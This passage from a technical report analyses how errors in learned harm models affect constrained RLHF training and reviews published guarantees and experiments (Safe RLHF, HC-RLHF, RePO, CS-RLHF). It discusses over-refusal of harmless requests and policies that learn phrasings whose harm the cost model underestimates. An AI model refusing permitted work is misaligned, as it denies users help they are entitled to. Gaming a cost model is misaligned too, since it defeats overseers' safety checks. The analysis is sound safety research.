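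$$-\Lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d,\,0\big)=\min_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\Big[-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the harm term of constrained training with its multiplier capped at $\Lambda$. A rectified penalty and a capped multiplier, like the one in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, are therefore two ways to write the same problem.

The identity makes the rectified penalty's response to errors easy to predict. As with any constraint, offsets move its limit and misses loosen it. In the example, a rectified penalty of weight 5 lets the policy answer 20% of harmful requests with a faultless harm model, 67% with 70% misses and all of them with 85% misses. With 5% false alarms and 30% misses, the constraint would need a multiplier of 20, but the cap is 5. The policy therefore goes over the limit, answers every harmless request and refuses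 every harmful one. With a weight of 25, the cap is above the multiplier needed, and the policy answers 44% of harmless requests, as under the constraint. A plain fixed penalty of 25 does worse, because it makes the policy refuse every harmless request.

When the limit is out of reach, the pressure on the policy stays at $\Lambda$ and helpfulness still has influence. The drawback is that the policy may exceed a limit it could have met. Pandit and colleagues prove a bound on that excess, but their proof compares the policy with one that satisfies the limit, so the bound doesn't apply when no such policy exists.

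### When a rule-based scheme applies the wrong rule

A rule-based reward can go wrong one step earlier, when each request is assigned a desired response, either compliance or refusal. Suppose that in the example the desired response earns an extra 5. If a harmful request is correctly assigned refusal, refusing earns 5 and answering earns 1, so the policy refuses. If a harmless request is wrongly assigned refusal, the rewards are the same, so the policy refuses that too.

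As long as each request keeps its assignment throughout training and the policy can learn the assignments, the damage equals the error rate. Wrong assignments on 5% of harmless requests cause 5% over-refusal, and wrong assignments on 70% of harmful requests make the policy answer 70% of them. The size of the bonus makes no difference once it exceeds 1. Requests don't share an allowance that errors could use up, so mistakes on some requests don't lead to refusals of others.

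If the assignment instead changes at random each time the request comes up, the errors average out, and the policy switches behavior at a threshold error rate, as it does under a fixed penalty. With a miss rate $m$, answering a harmful request earns $1+5m$ on average and refusing it earns $5(1-m)$. Answering earns more once $m$ exceeds 40%, half the miss rate that a fixed penalty of 5 can withstand. The threshold is lower because a wrong rule rewards the policy for answering a harmful request, whereas a missed harm under a fixed penalty only goes unpenalized. The scheme tolerates more false alarms, however, since the policy keeps answering harmless requests until 60% of their assignments are wrong, compared with 20% under the fixed penalty. These calculations, like the worked example, are this report's own. They cover only errors in choosing the rule, not the grader's mistakes about whether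 a response follows it.

### Errors that repeat, and policies that are not at the optimum

The difference between repeated and random errors matters just as much for the other schemes. In the worked example, every flag is an independent random draw, but a real harm model gives the same text the same score every time. At the opposite extreme, the harm model would always flag answers to a particular 5% of harmless requests, always miss answers to a particular 30% of harmful ones, and be right about the rest. The policy could then learn which requests bring a penalty.

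Under a fixed penalty, the policy answers 95% of harmless requests and 30% of harmful ones, whether the penalty is 5 or 25. Under the constraint, it answers the same requests and then uses its allowance to answer some of the rest. If it spreads the allowance evenly, it answers about 96% of harmless requests and 42% of harmful ones, so over-refusal is 4%, down from 56% in the earlier calculation. With repeated misses on 70% of harmful requests, the policy answers 70% of harmful requests under the fixed penalty and 90% under the constraint. Both results are 70 points worse than their starting points of 0% and 20%.

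Much of the apparent difference between the schemes thus comes from the assumption that errors average out. In practice, they probably do so only partly. An error tied to a topic repeats on every request about that topic, but one tied to a word disappears when the policy phrases its response differently. The rate of word-tied errors therefore depends on the policy, a dependence that the formula for $\hat H$ rules out. Cai and colleagues show that the training signal then retains a covariance term between the harm model's mistakes and the features that training makes more or less common. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) uses a more general model of reward errors than Wang and colleagues do, and notes that this model includes errors that change which policy is optimal. A policy that searches for such errors is a more serious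 problem than any fixed rate of mistakes.

An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows how poorly the uniform formula can predict a real run. They trained a small mathematics model with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% of those in riskier ones, such as decimals. In both cases $1-f-m$ is positive (0.75 and 0.35), so the formula predicts that the model will still improve, but more slowly. Instead, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. Training with corrections that assume constant error rates raised the score to between 31% and 32%, about what the same model reached with an ordinary rule-based checker. Since those corrections ignore the differences between formats, the uneven rates can't fully explain the drop.

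The example also lets the policy decide about each request separately, whereas a language model generalizes, so training it to refuse some harmless requests will make it refuse similar ones. The calculation doesn't determine which 44% of harmless requests the constrained policy answers, but a real policy would probably keep answering the most innocuous ones and refuse those that look a little like harmful requests. The results also depend on the proportion of harmful requests. If only 1% of requests were harmful, a policy could answer all the harmful ones and satisfy the limit of 0.02 even with a faultless harm model, whereas the fixed penalty would still make it refuse them all.

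Finally, the calculations assume that the policy reaches its optimum, but in real training the drift penalty keeps it closer to the starting model. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of answering by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the gain from answering instead of refusing. If the starting model answers half of all requests and $\beta=1$, the policy trained with the fixed penalty of 5 answers 1.8% of harmful requests when the harm model is faultless and 38% when it misses 70% of harmful answers. Without the drift penalty, it answered none in either case. The constrained policy still goes from 20% to 67%, because the multiplier adjusts until the allowance is used up. The increase is 36 points under the fixed penalty and 47 under the constraint, so the fixed penalty still does better, but by much less than the table suggests.

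## What the published guarantees promise when harm is estimated

The calculations above work out the damage from an error of known size. Several papers instead prove that a training method keeps average harm at or near its limit. The theorems below all concern constraints or penalties, not rule-based rewards.

Each theorem is about either the true cost $C^*$ or the learned cost $C$. The two averages are related by

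$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C^*]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[C^*-C].$$

A theorem about learned cost limits only the first term on the right. The second term is the cost model's average underestimate of harm on the trained policy's responses. If it is 1.5, a policy with a guaranteed learned cost of at most 0 may have a true cost as high as 1.5.

### Testing the average cost on held-out prompts

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the final policy meets its limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee through a method called HC-RLHF. The developer chooses a limit $d$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$, and HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts for a final test.

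The first step trains the policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

$$\bar C+K(\delta)\,S\le d,$$

where $\bar C$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs. The factor $K(\delta)$ depends on the batch size and the number of test prompts. With $\delta=0.1$, 4,000 test prompts and 128 responses per step (counting all four GPUs together), it comes to about 0.5, so the average cost has to be half a standard deviation below the limit. The margin is there because training checks the policy against its prompts many times, and a policy can look safe by luck.

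In the second step, the trained policy answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The method then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost. The bound is the mean score on the $n$ held-out prompts plus $t\,S/\sqrt{n}$, where $S$ is the sample standard deviation of the scores and $t$ is about 1.28 at 90% confidence. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

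By the theorem, the method has a probability of at most $\delta$ of returning a policy whose average learned cost exceeds the limit. This assumes that the test prompts are independent, their average score is roughly normally distributed, and users will send the same mix of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if users rephrase requests to evade detection. The printed algorithm also mistakenly compares the bound with zero whatever the limit, so the proof as written applies only when the limit is zero.

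The 90% guarantee accounts for bad luck in the draw of test prompts but not for bias in the cost model. If every score is 1.5 too low, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the test's margin is 0.1, which is too small to absorb an error of 1.5. If every score is 1.5 too high, the guarantee still holds, but the policy has to meet a stricter limit, and a policy that refuses everything could pass. The test does help when false alarms make the limit impossible to meet, because the developer at least learns that the policy has failed.

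A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on pairwise comparisons alone. They leave out the classification terms that set the zero point of Safe RLHF's costs, so the offset error could be any size. The theorem remains correct, but an average cost below zero no longer means that annotators would call the typical response safe.

Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with $\delta=0.1$ and a limit of zero. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, 30 clean runs would occur about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee, though only just. But they used the same cost model to define failure, so the experiment couldn't have detected bias in that model.

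In a second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained separately with each method at five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, $-4$ and $-7$ but missed $-9$ and $-12$, while HC-RLHF met all five. Training with an adaptive multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, can therefore produce a model whose cost is above the limit even when scored by the cost model used in training. GPT-4o-mini, serving as an outside judge, compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. These comparisons favor HC-RLHF but don't measure how often either method's responses are harmful.

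If people labeled each held-out response in the final test as harmful or harmless, the same proof would bound the share of responses that people consider harmful. With 4,000 labels and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative to the $t$-test, gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points. This guarantee would hold however wrong the cost model was, but it would require 4,000 human labels for each candidate policy.

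*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also deals with sampling error, for a method (LARA) that doesn't train the language model. In its simplest form, LARA estimates $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts, then has the model write several responses and picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. The theorem bounds the distance between this estimate and the ideal multiplier $\lambda^*$. It treats the reward and cost models as fixed, so $\lambda^*$ is ideal only for the learned cost, and errors in the cost model change $\lambda^*$ itself.

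The bound is also very loose. One of its terms contains the factor $e^{4(R_{\max}+\Lambda C_{\max})/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and cost and $\Lambda$ is the largest multiplier considered. With $R_{\max}=C_{\max}=\beta=1$ and $\Lambda=2$, bringing that term below 1 takes almost seven billion sampled responses per prompt. When the calibration prompts don't match real use, the paper suggests re-estimating $\lambda$ on resampled prompts and choosing a high value from the results. This heuristic has no proof, and resampling prompts doesn't reveal a bias that affects them all.

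In the paper's evaluation, the measured reduction in harm depended on which model judged it. When the method picked among whole responses, raising $\lambda$ from zero to $\lambda^*$ clearly reduced harm according to a separate cost model from the Safe RLHF team, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings hardly changed. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF team's models. That may be right, but the evaluation doesn't show how much true harm the multiplier removed.

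### How large a fixed weight has to be

Pandit and colleagues prove their guarantee for the rectified penalty, which charges a fixed weight $\Lambda$ on any excess of average cost over the limit. The theorem assumes that every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, that some policy meets the limit, and that training finds the exact optimum of the penalized objective. The resulting policy then earns at least as much average reward as the best policy within the limit. If also

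$$\Lambda\ge\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon},$$

its average learned cost is at most $d+\varepsilon$.

The proof is by contradiction. If the optimal policy exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$, its penalty would be more than $\Lambda\varepsilon\ge R_{\max}$, so its total score would be negative. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its score is its average reward, which is assumed to be at least zero. That policy would then score higher than the supposed optimum.

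But the assumptions allow negative rewards. Suppose the best policy within the limit earns $-R_{\max}$, while another earns $R_{\max}$ and exceeds the limit by $1.5\varepsilon$. With $\Lambda=R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the second policy scores $R_{\max}-1.5R_{\max}=-0.5R_{\max}$, which is higher than the first policy's score, although it breaks the stated bound. If average rewards can be negative, $\Lambda$ has to be $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

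Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10. The cost model of Pandit and colleagues gives a probability of harm between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the boundary. Keeping average cost within 0.05 of the limit then requires a weight of 200, or 400 if rewards can go down to $-10$. The paper says that a "fixed moderate" weight is enough in practice and does not use $R_{\max}$. One of the weights it tests, 30, already reduced helpfulness noticeably. With that weight and a limit of 0.5, the theorem allows an average cost of up to 0.83. If rewards can go down to $-10$, it allows 1.17, which is above the cost model's maximum of 1. Whether a moderate weight controls harm therefore has to be tested experimentally.

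The guarantee can also hold while the policy does a lot of harm. In the worked example, rewards run from 0 to 1, so a policy trained with a rectified penalty of weight 5 may exceed the limit of 0.02 by up to 0.2. When the harm model has a miss rate of 85%, the policy's estimated harm stays within the limit even though it answers every harmful request. The theorem's guarantee about reward is also weak, because it ensures at least the reward of the best policy within the limit, but false alarms can make that policy refuse most harmless requests.

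Pandit and colleagues argue that an adaptive multiplier can't offer such a guarantee, because the known results apply only to an average over the policies produced during training, and nobody can average large language models in this way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their own theorem describes the exact optimum of the penalized problem, and the exact optimum of the constrained problem stays within the limit. Neither fact determines where training will stop for a real network.

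### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Even with an accurate cost model, a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a policy that gives one answer with a cost of $-10$ and another with a cost of 5 meets a limit of zero. In their experiments, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit but which gave unsafe responses to nearly half the prompts. Further training under the average constraint made it no safer.

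Their method, RePO, requires every response to have a cost of zero or less, and enforces this by penalizing

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C(x,y),0)\big].$$

Pandit and colleagues use a similar rectified penalty but take the maximum after averaging. For costs of $-10$ and 5, their penalty is zero, while RePO's is $2.5\lambda$. In each training step, RePO considers only helpfulness for responses that score as safe and applies the cost only to those that score as unsafe. The weight $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average of $\max(C,0)$ and never falls.

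The theorem behind RePO shows that this penalty is equivalent to the constraint on every response if the penalty's weight can grow without limit. The theorem applies only to the learned cost. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap the weight to keep it manageable, which can leave some violations in place.

False alarms probably do more damage when the constraint applies to each response. With an average constraint, a harmless answer that wrongly scores 2 is offset by another that scores $-2$. RePO penalizes the first answer in full, whatever the others score. RePO's weight also can't fall, so a steady rate of false alarms pushes it up to its cap. If the cap is high enough, random false alarms make the policy refuse everything, as they did in the worked example under a fixed penalty of 25.

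This is an inference, since the main experiments of Peng and colleagues don't count refusals of harmless requests. Their helpfulness results show no sign of a problem. Starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, RePO raised the average helpfulness reward by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. But these averages come from the test prompts of a safety dataset, so they may be a poor guide to how the models handle everyday requests that merely contain alarming words.

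The results also show that responses can satisfy the learned constraint without being safe. According to the cost model, 96% of the RePO policy's responses met the constraint, but GPT-4 judged only 72% of its responses to be safe. The figures for Safe RLHF were 91% and 51%. Part of the gap must come from the evaluation data, because the cost model and GPT-4 scored responses to largely different sets of prompts.

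*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) prevents compensation in another way, by comparing the policy's whole distribution of costs with a reference's. Its method, RAD, uses first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that, for every threshold, the share of the policy's responses with a cost above that threshold be no larger than the reference's. An answer with a cost of $-10$ can't make up for one with a cost of 5, because the two count at different thresholds. Developers can also weight parts of the distribution differently, for example to emphasize the most harmful responses.

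Offset and scale errors don't affect a dominance constraint, provided the same cost model scores both the policy's responses and the reference's. Adding 1.5 to every cost or tripling every cost changes both distributions in the same way, so each comparison comes out as before. With a limit on average cost, an offset error can change whether a policy meets the limit, and so can a scale error unless the limit is zero. A dominance constraint doesn't correct for errors that vary from response to response. If the policy learns phrasings whose harm the cost model underestimates, its cost distribution will appear to improve when its true harm has not fallen. The safety a dominance constraint requires also depends on the reference, because a policy only has to be as safe as the reference to pass.

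### Bounds that include estimation error

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives a bound on true cost. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. The theory assumes that annotators' comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true cost $C^*$, and that people call a response unsafe with probability $\sigma(C^*)$. It also assumes that some policy has an average true cost below zero, and that the developer knows an upper bound $\rho$ on the multiplier needed.

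In each of $K$ rounds, the method trains a policy with the current multiplier, samples $N$ of its responses and asks $M$ people to label each one. Each response's cost is the log-odds of its share of "unsafe" labels, so 8 out of 10 gives a cost of 1.39. The method then raises or lowers the multiplier according to the average cost. After the last round, it returns a policy picked at random from the $K$ rounds.

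Leaving out logarithms, constants and a factor that depends on the starting multiplier, the theorem bounds the excess of average true cost over a limit of zero by

$$\frac{C_{\max}}{\sqrt K}+\frac{C_{\max}}{\sqrt N}+\frac{W}{\sqrt M}+\alpha(C_{\max})\,\kappa_c+\frac{\alpha(R_{\max})}{\rho}\,\kappa_r.$$

The first term is the error left by stopping after $K$ rounds. The next two come from measuring the policy's harm with a limited number of responses and labels per response. $W$ is a constant that depends on $C_{\max}$. The last two terms come from learning harm and helpfulness from limited comparisons.

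The factors $\kappa_c$ and $\kappa_r$ measure how poorly the harm and helpfulness comparisons cover the responses of the best policy within the limit and of the policies that training produces. A response that appears in no comparison contributes the maximum, however large the dataset is. The bound therefore gets worse when training moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the data, where exploitable errors are also likely.

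The multiplier $\alpha(C_{\max})$ is at least $(e^{C_{\max}}+e^{-C_{\max}}+2)$ times the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs. The exponential arises because annotators almost always agree when two costs are far apart, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. With only 100 prompts and 100 possible responses, a maximum cost of 5 makes $\alpha$ larger than 15,000, so $\kappa_c$ would have to be below 1/15,000 to bring its term below 1. For real language, the bound only shows which conditions make violations worse and doesn't give a useful estimate of their size.

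The design still protects against an offset in the learned costs, because people, rather than the cost model, measure average harm against the limit. The remaining risk comes from the theorem's assumptions. If annotators are consistently too strict, the "true" cost in the theorem is too strict as well. The analysis also gives each prompt–response pair a separate score, but a neural network shares what it learns between responses, so a word like "lockpick" could raise the cost of many harmless answers. The paper leaves the extension to such models for future work.

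A second version of the method gathers new comparisons during training and favors responses that the data cover poorly. This replaces $\kappa_c$ and $\kappa_r$ in the bound with a term proportional to $\sqrt{|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|/K}$, where $|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible prompt–response pairs and $K$ is the number of rounds. The term would become small only if there were about as many rounds as possible pairs.

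The experiments don't use the procedure the theorem describes, because collecting human labels during training is expensive. One version fixes the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another adjusts it using a cost model released by the Safe RLHF team, so it again depends on where a learned model places zero.

Pandit and colleagues also allow for errors in the reward and cost models, but only when choosing among several sampled responses. They assume a limit on both models' mean squared error over the starting model's responses, and bound the resulting loss in the penalized objective. The bound multiplies the typical error by a factor that grows as the best responses become rarer under the starting model. If the best response has a 1% chance, an error of 0.1 becomes $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$. An intermediate step also multiplies the error by $1+\lambda$, because the penalty weight $\lambda$ magnifies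 errors in the cost. The final theorem omits this factor, which would be 31 for a weight of 30.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a simpler method, SACPO, which trains for one quality and then for the other with standard algorithms such as DPO, using a multiplier chosen in advance. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, which proposes a competing method, SACPO's bound also depends on how well the data cover the relevant responses, and it includes the gap between the chosen multiplier and the optimal one. This gap can be arbitrarily large because SACPO has no step that learns the optimal multiplier. P-SACPO, a variant that merges the weights of separately trained models, has no guarantee.

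Errors in the harm model can widen the gap. In the worked example, they raised the multiplier needed to meet the limit from 1 to 20. A developer who had chosen 1 in advance would therefore exceed the limit on estimated harm, but switching to 20 would only add needless refusals.

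## Experiments that compare adaptive and fixed weights on harm

An ideal test of the theoretical predictions would train the same real language model with an adaptive multiplier and with a fixed weight, first using a sound harm model and then a deliberately damaged one. A limited search found no such experiment for harmlessness training, but two papers come close. Dai and colleagues compared an adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights, all using the same kind of cost model. Pandit and colleagues used two different cost models, training with an adaptive multiplier and with a rectified penalty for each.

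### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, which often follows harmful instructions. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues had the current policy write responses, paid annotators to label and rank them, trained new reward and cost models on the results, and then trained the policy against both. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts by hand to attack the latest policy and added the ones that exposed weaknesses to the prompt set.

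On the team's evaluation prompts, annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final policy's. Human judges also compared the policies' responses in pairs. The resulting Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses, put the final policy 364 points above Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points above it on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the equivalent win rates are 80% and 82%. The gain in helpfulness makes it unlikely that the final policy reduced harm by refusing most requests.

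The cost models used to get this result ordered about a quarter of response pairs wrongly, and in the last two rounds they misclassified about one test response in seven. Constrained training can therefore reduce harm sharply even when the cost model makes many mistakes.

This doesn't show that the adaptive multiplier caused the improvement, because Dai and colleagues report no fixed-weight policy that went through the same three rounds. The project's own crowdworkers also labeled both the training data and the final responses, so the 2.45% figure probably leaves out any kind of harm that they missed in the training data and that the cost model was therefore not trained to detect.

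### Seven fixed weights against one multiplier

To compare fixed weights with an adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained policies with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those policies still improved less than the one trained with the adaptive multiplier.

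Their explanation is that the multiplier falls once average cost meets the limit, so training stops sacrificing helpfulness for more harmlessness than the limit requires. That may be right, but it can't fully explain the adaptive weight's advantage. If training reached the optimum, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would give the same policy. The advantage must then come either from the path that training took or from the sweep missing a good fixed weight. The sweep has only two values between 0.5 and 5.

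The drift penalty may also have put the large weights at a disadvantage. Safe RLHF divides reward and cost by $1+\lambda$ but leaves the drift penalty alone. Multiplying its objective by $1+\lambda$, which doesn't change the best policy for a given multiplier, gives

$$R-\lambda C-(1+\lambda)\,\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the drift penalty in this form has a weight of 0.1 when $\lambda=1$ and 5.05 when $\lambda=100$. The formula for reward shaping suggests that the fixed-weight runs kept the usual drift penalty of 0.1. If so, the penalty was as strong as Safe RLHF's at the same $\lambda$ for the policy trained with a weight of 1, but only about a fiftieth as strong for the policy trained with a weight of 100. The second policy may have been unhelpful partly because it drifted too far.

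Dai and colleagues added no errors to the cost scores, so the sweep compares weights and doesn't test robustness in general. But for a fixed penalty, a scale error is equivalent to a change of weight, as calculated earlier. The sweep therefore shows that a fixed penalty with a weight of 1 loses helpfulness if the cost model's scores are five times too large, and loses harmlessness if they are half as large as they should be. No matching run tested the adaptive multiplier with rescaled scores. Calculation suggests that it would lose little when the limit is zero, as it was in the first round.

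### What happened when the same team changed the harm signal

In another run, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safety labels, not rankings, and used its raw output as the cost. The resulting policy improved much less in harmlessness than the one trained with the usual cost model. A plausible reason is that the classifier is trained to separate harmful from harmless responses but not directly trained to tell which of two harmful responses is worse. It would then give little guidance for improving a policy whose responses are mostly harmful.

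Two years later, the same research group made a larger change. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applied Safe RLHF to three Alpaca models, once with the *BeaverTails* data and once with a newer dataset. People and AI systems annotated the newer dataset together, which made the labels more consistent. The table shows how often each trained policy beat its starting model.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, older data | Helpfulness, newer data | Harmlessness, older data | Harmlessness, newer data |
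|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (first Llama) | 76.8% | 87.3% | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca (Llama 2) | 78.7% | 87.4% | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca (Llama 3) | 74.9% | 87.8% | 77.1% | 92.5% |

With the older data, the policies were both less helpful and less harmless. If noisier labels had mainly caused false alarms and refusals, helpfulness should have fallen but harmlessness should not. But the reward model changed along with the cost model, so the table can't separate their effects. The newer dataset also contains responses from all three starting models, which may matter as much as cleaner labels. Both versions used the adaptive multiplier, so the comparison can't show whether helpfulness and harmlessness would have fallen further with a fixed penalty.

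### The audit of Safe RLHF's cost model

Pandit and colleagues miscount the labels, as explained earlier, when they argue that pairwise comparisons push the costs of safe responses above zero. A second calculation in their appendix puts the safe response where Safe RLHF's formula expects the more harmful one. The safe response has a cost of $-0.92$ and the unsafe one a cost of 2.61, both on the correct side of zero. With the two swapped, they compute a loss of 12.2 and conclude that training would push the cost model away from these good scores. With the two in the correct places, the loss is 0.44.

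Their measurements are more worrying than their theory. The audit mentioned earlier used prompts from their own test set. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy, Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94, 86 of them correctly, while their own cost model passed 786, of which human experts confirmed 714. On responses from their own policy, the experts confirmed 842 of the 898 that their cost model passed and 217 of the 230 that Safe RLHF's passed.

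When Safe RLHF's cost model passed a response as safe, it was right about as often as the rival model, but it wrongly flagged most safe responses. It passed at most 12% of the safe responses from the Safe RLHF policy and at most 26% of those from the other policy. In a second test, on 1,000 labeled examples from the Safe RLHF data, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but passed only 44 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. The rival model, which Pandit and colleagues retrained on that data for a fair comparison, reached 97.0%.

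They scored each cost model from 0 to 1 on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, weighting harmless prompts 70% and harmful ones 30%. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07, their cost model scored 0.91, and human judges scored 0.89.

These figures are hard to reconcile with what the developers of Safe RLHF report. Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds and measured its classification accuracy at 85.83%. That model scored most of the final policy's responses as harmless. In the later *PKU-SafeRLHF* work, human annotators graded responses for safety, and the cost model's zero fell where the grades changed from unsafe to safe. The test included responses from models that had not contributed to the training data. This is evidence that the zero was well placed, but it comes from the cost model's own developers and concerns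 a newer version.

The conflict may result from differences in the cost model tested and the cutoff used. Safe RLHF has a unified cost model and a separate one for each round. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* takes its costs from the unified model, but Pandit and colleagues don't say which version they tested. They give the boundary as zero in one appendix, but their examples show Safe RLHF's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If they converted the costs to probabilities with the logistic function, 0.5 is the correct boundary, and the false alarms in their examples are real. If they rescaled the costs in some other way, a cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary.

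The rival's 97.0% is also somewhat suspect. Annotators of the related *BeaverTails* data agreed on only about 82% of safety labels, and the specialized safety classifier in *PKU-SafeRLHF* reached 93% on its own test. A model trained on such labels shouldn't easily reach 97% unless this test set was unusually clean or easy. The audit shows that some version of the cost model, used with some cutoff, produced a great many false alarms, but not that the cost model did so while it was training the Safe RLHF policy.

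### Why the policy didn't refuse most requests

By the human counts on XSTest given earlier, the Safe RLHF policy over-refused at most 29 of 250 harmless prompts, only four more than the policy it was compared with, although Safe RLHF's cost model scored only 18 of its answers to those prompts as safe. If the cost model really scored most safe answers as harmful, one might have expected the policy to learn to refuse almost everything.

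One explanation is that refusing didn't help the policy, which learns from differences between the scores of possible responses, because the cost model seems to have penalized refusals too. Pandit and colleagues print examples in which the model scored a refusal to suggest a good place for a murder at 0.985, a refusal to say where to buy cannabis at 0.833, and a harmless list of ways to kill time at an airport at 0.586. These examples give no sign that refusals avoided the penalty, but the responses answer different prompts and critics of the model selected them, so they can't show how a refusal and an answer to the same prompt would compare.

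The training curve that Dai and colleagues show for the first round is evidence against this explanation. If nearly every response had counted as harmful, the multiplier would have kept rising, but it came down after the policy met the limit. During that run, at least, the cost model must have scored enough responses as harmless to bring the average cost below zero.

So the audit and the original training more likely used the cost model under different conditions. The audited prompts were full of sensitive words and disguised requests, and the cost model's version and cutoff may also have differed. A misplaced cutoff in the audit would make the cost model look very inaccurate, but it wouldn't have affected the policy. If so, the audit can't serve as an example of constrained training that worked despite an extreme false-alarm rate.

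### Comparisons that change several things at once

Pandit and colleagues' CS-RLHF replaces both Safe RLHF's cost model and its multiplier. People compared the two methods' policies on 1,172 prompts. CS-RLHF had a win rate of 0.595 on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win, and a reported 0.544 on helpfulness. (The printed helpfulness counts of 602 wins, 503 losses and 67 ties give 0.542.) The abstract's figure of roughly 60% for both is therefore too high for helpfulness. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, CS-RLHF's own cost model rated 106 of CS-RLHF's responses safe and 22 of Safe RLHF's. The cost model's mistakes would favor CS-RLHF's policy, which was trained on it.

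SACPO, the stepwise method whose multiplier the developer chooses in advance, did about as well as CS-RLHF on harmlessness. On the 1,172 prompts, 922 of SACPO's responses and 919 of CS-RLHF's passed the new cost model, which SACPO had no access to during training. Human judges also found the two close on harmlessness, with a win rate of 0.519 for CS-RLHF, but they preferred CS-RLHF on helpfulness, with a win rate of 0.600. An adaptive multiplier is evidently not necessary for a fairly harmless policy, but the training algorithms differ too much to attribute any of these results to the weight alone.

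Pandit and colleagues also compared changing and fixed weights within CS-RLHF. With a weight that changed during training between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe jailbreak responses moved below the cost model's threshold. With a fixed weight of 30, every response scored as safe, but helpfulness scores fell substantially. Pandit and colleagues attribute the weaker safety of the changing weight to instability. A simpler explanation is that the changing weight was never more than a third of the fixed one. A fair test would have included a fixed weight between 3 and 10.

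### Two cost models under two schemes

The most informative experiment, by Pandit and colleagues, separates the contributions of their cost model and their penalty. (Another appendix still lists this separation as future work.) They trained one policy for each combination of cost model and penalty scheme, and people judged the responses. The prompts came from their own evaluation data and from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark from which they used 200 prompts. WildGuard, the safety classifier discussed earlier, also judged the JailbreakBench responses. The table gives percentages for their own prompts and counts for the 200 from JailbreakBench.

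| Cost model | Scheme | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 114 | 94 | 106 |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 135 | 125 | 127 |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 142 | 129 | 136 |
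| CS-RLHF | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 183 | 171 | 187 |

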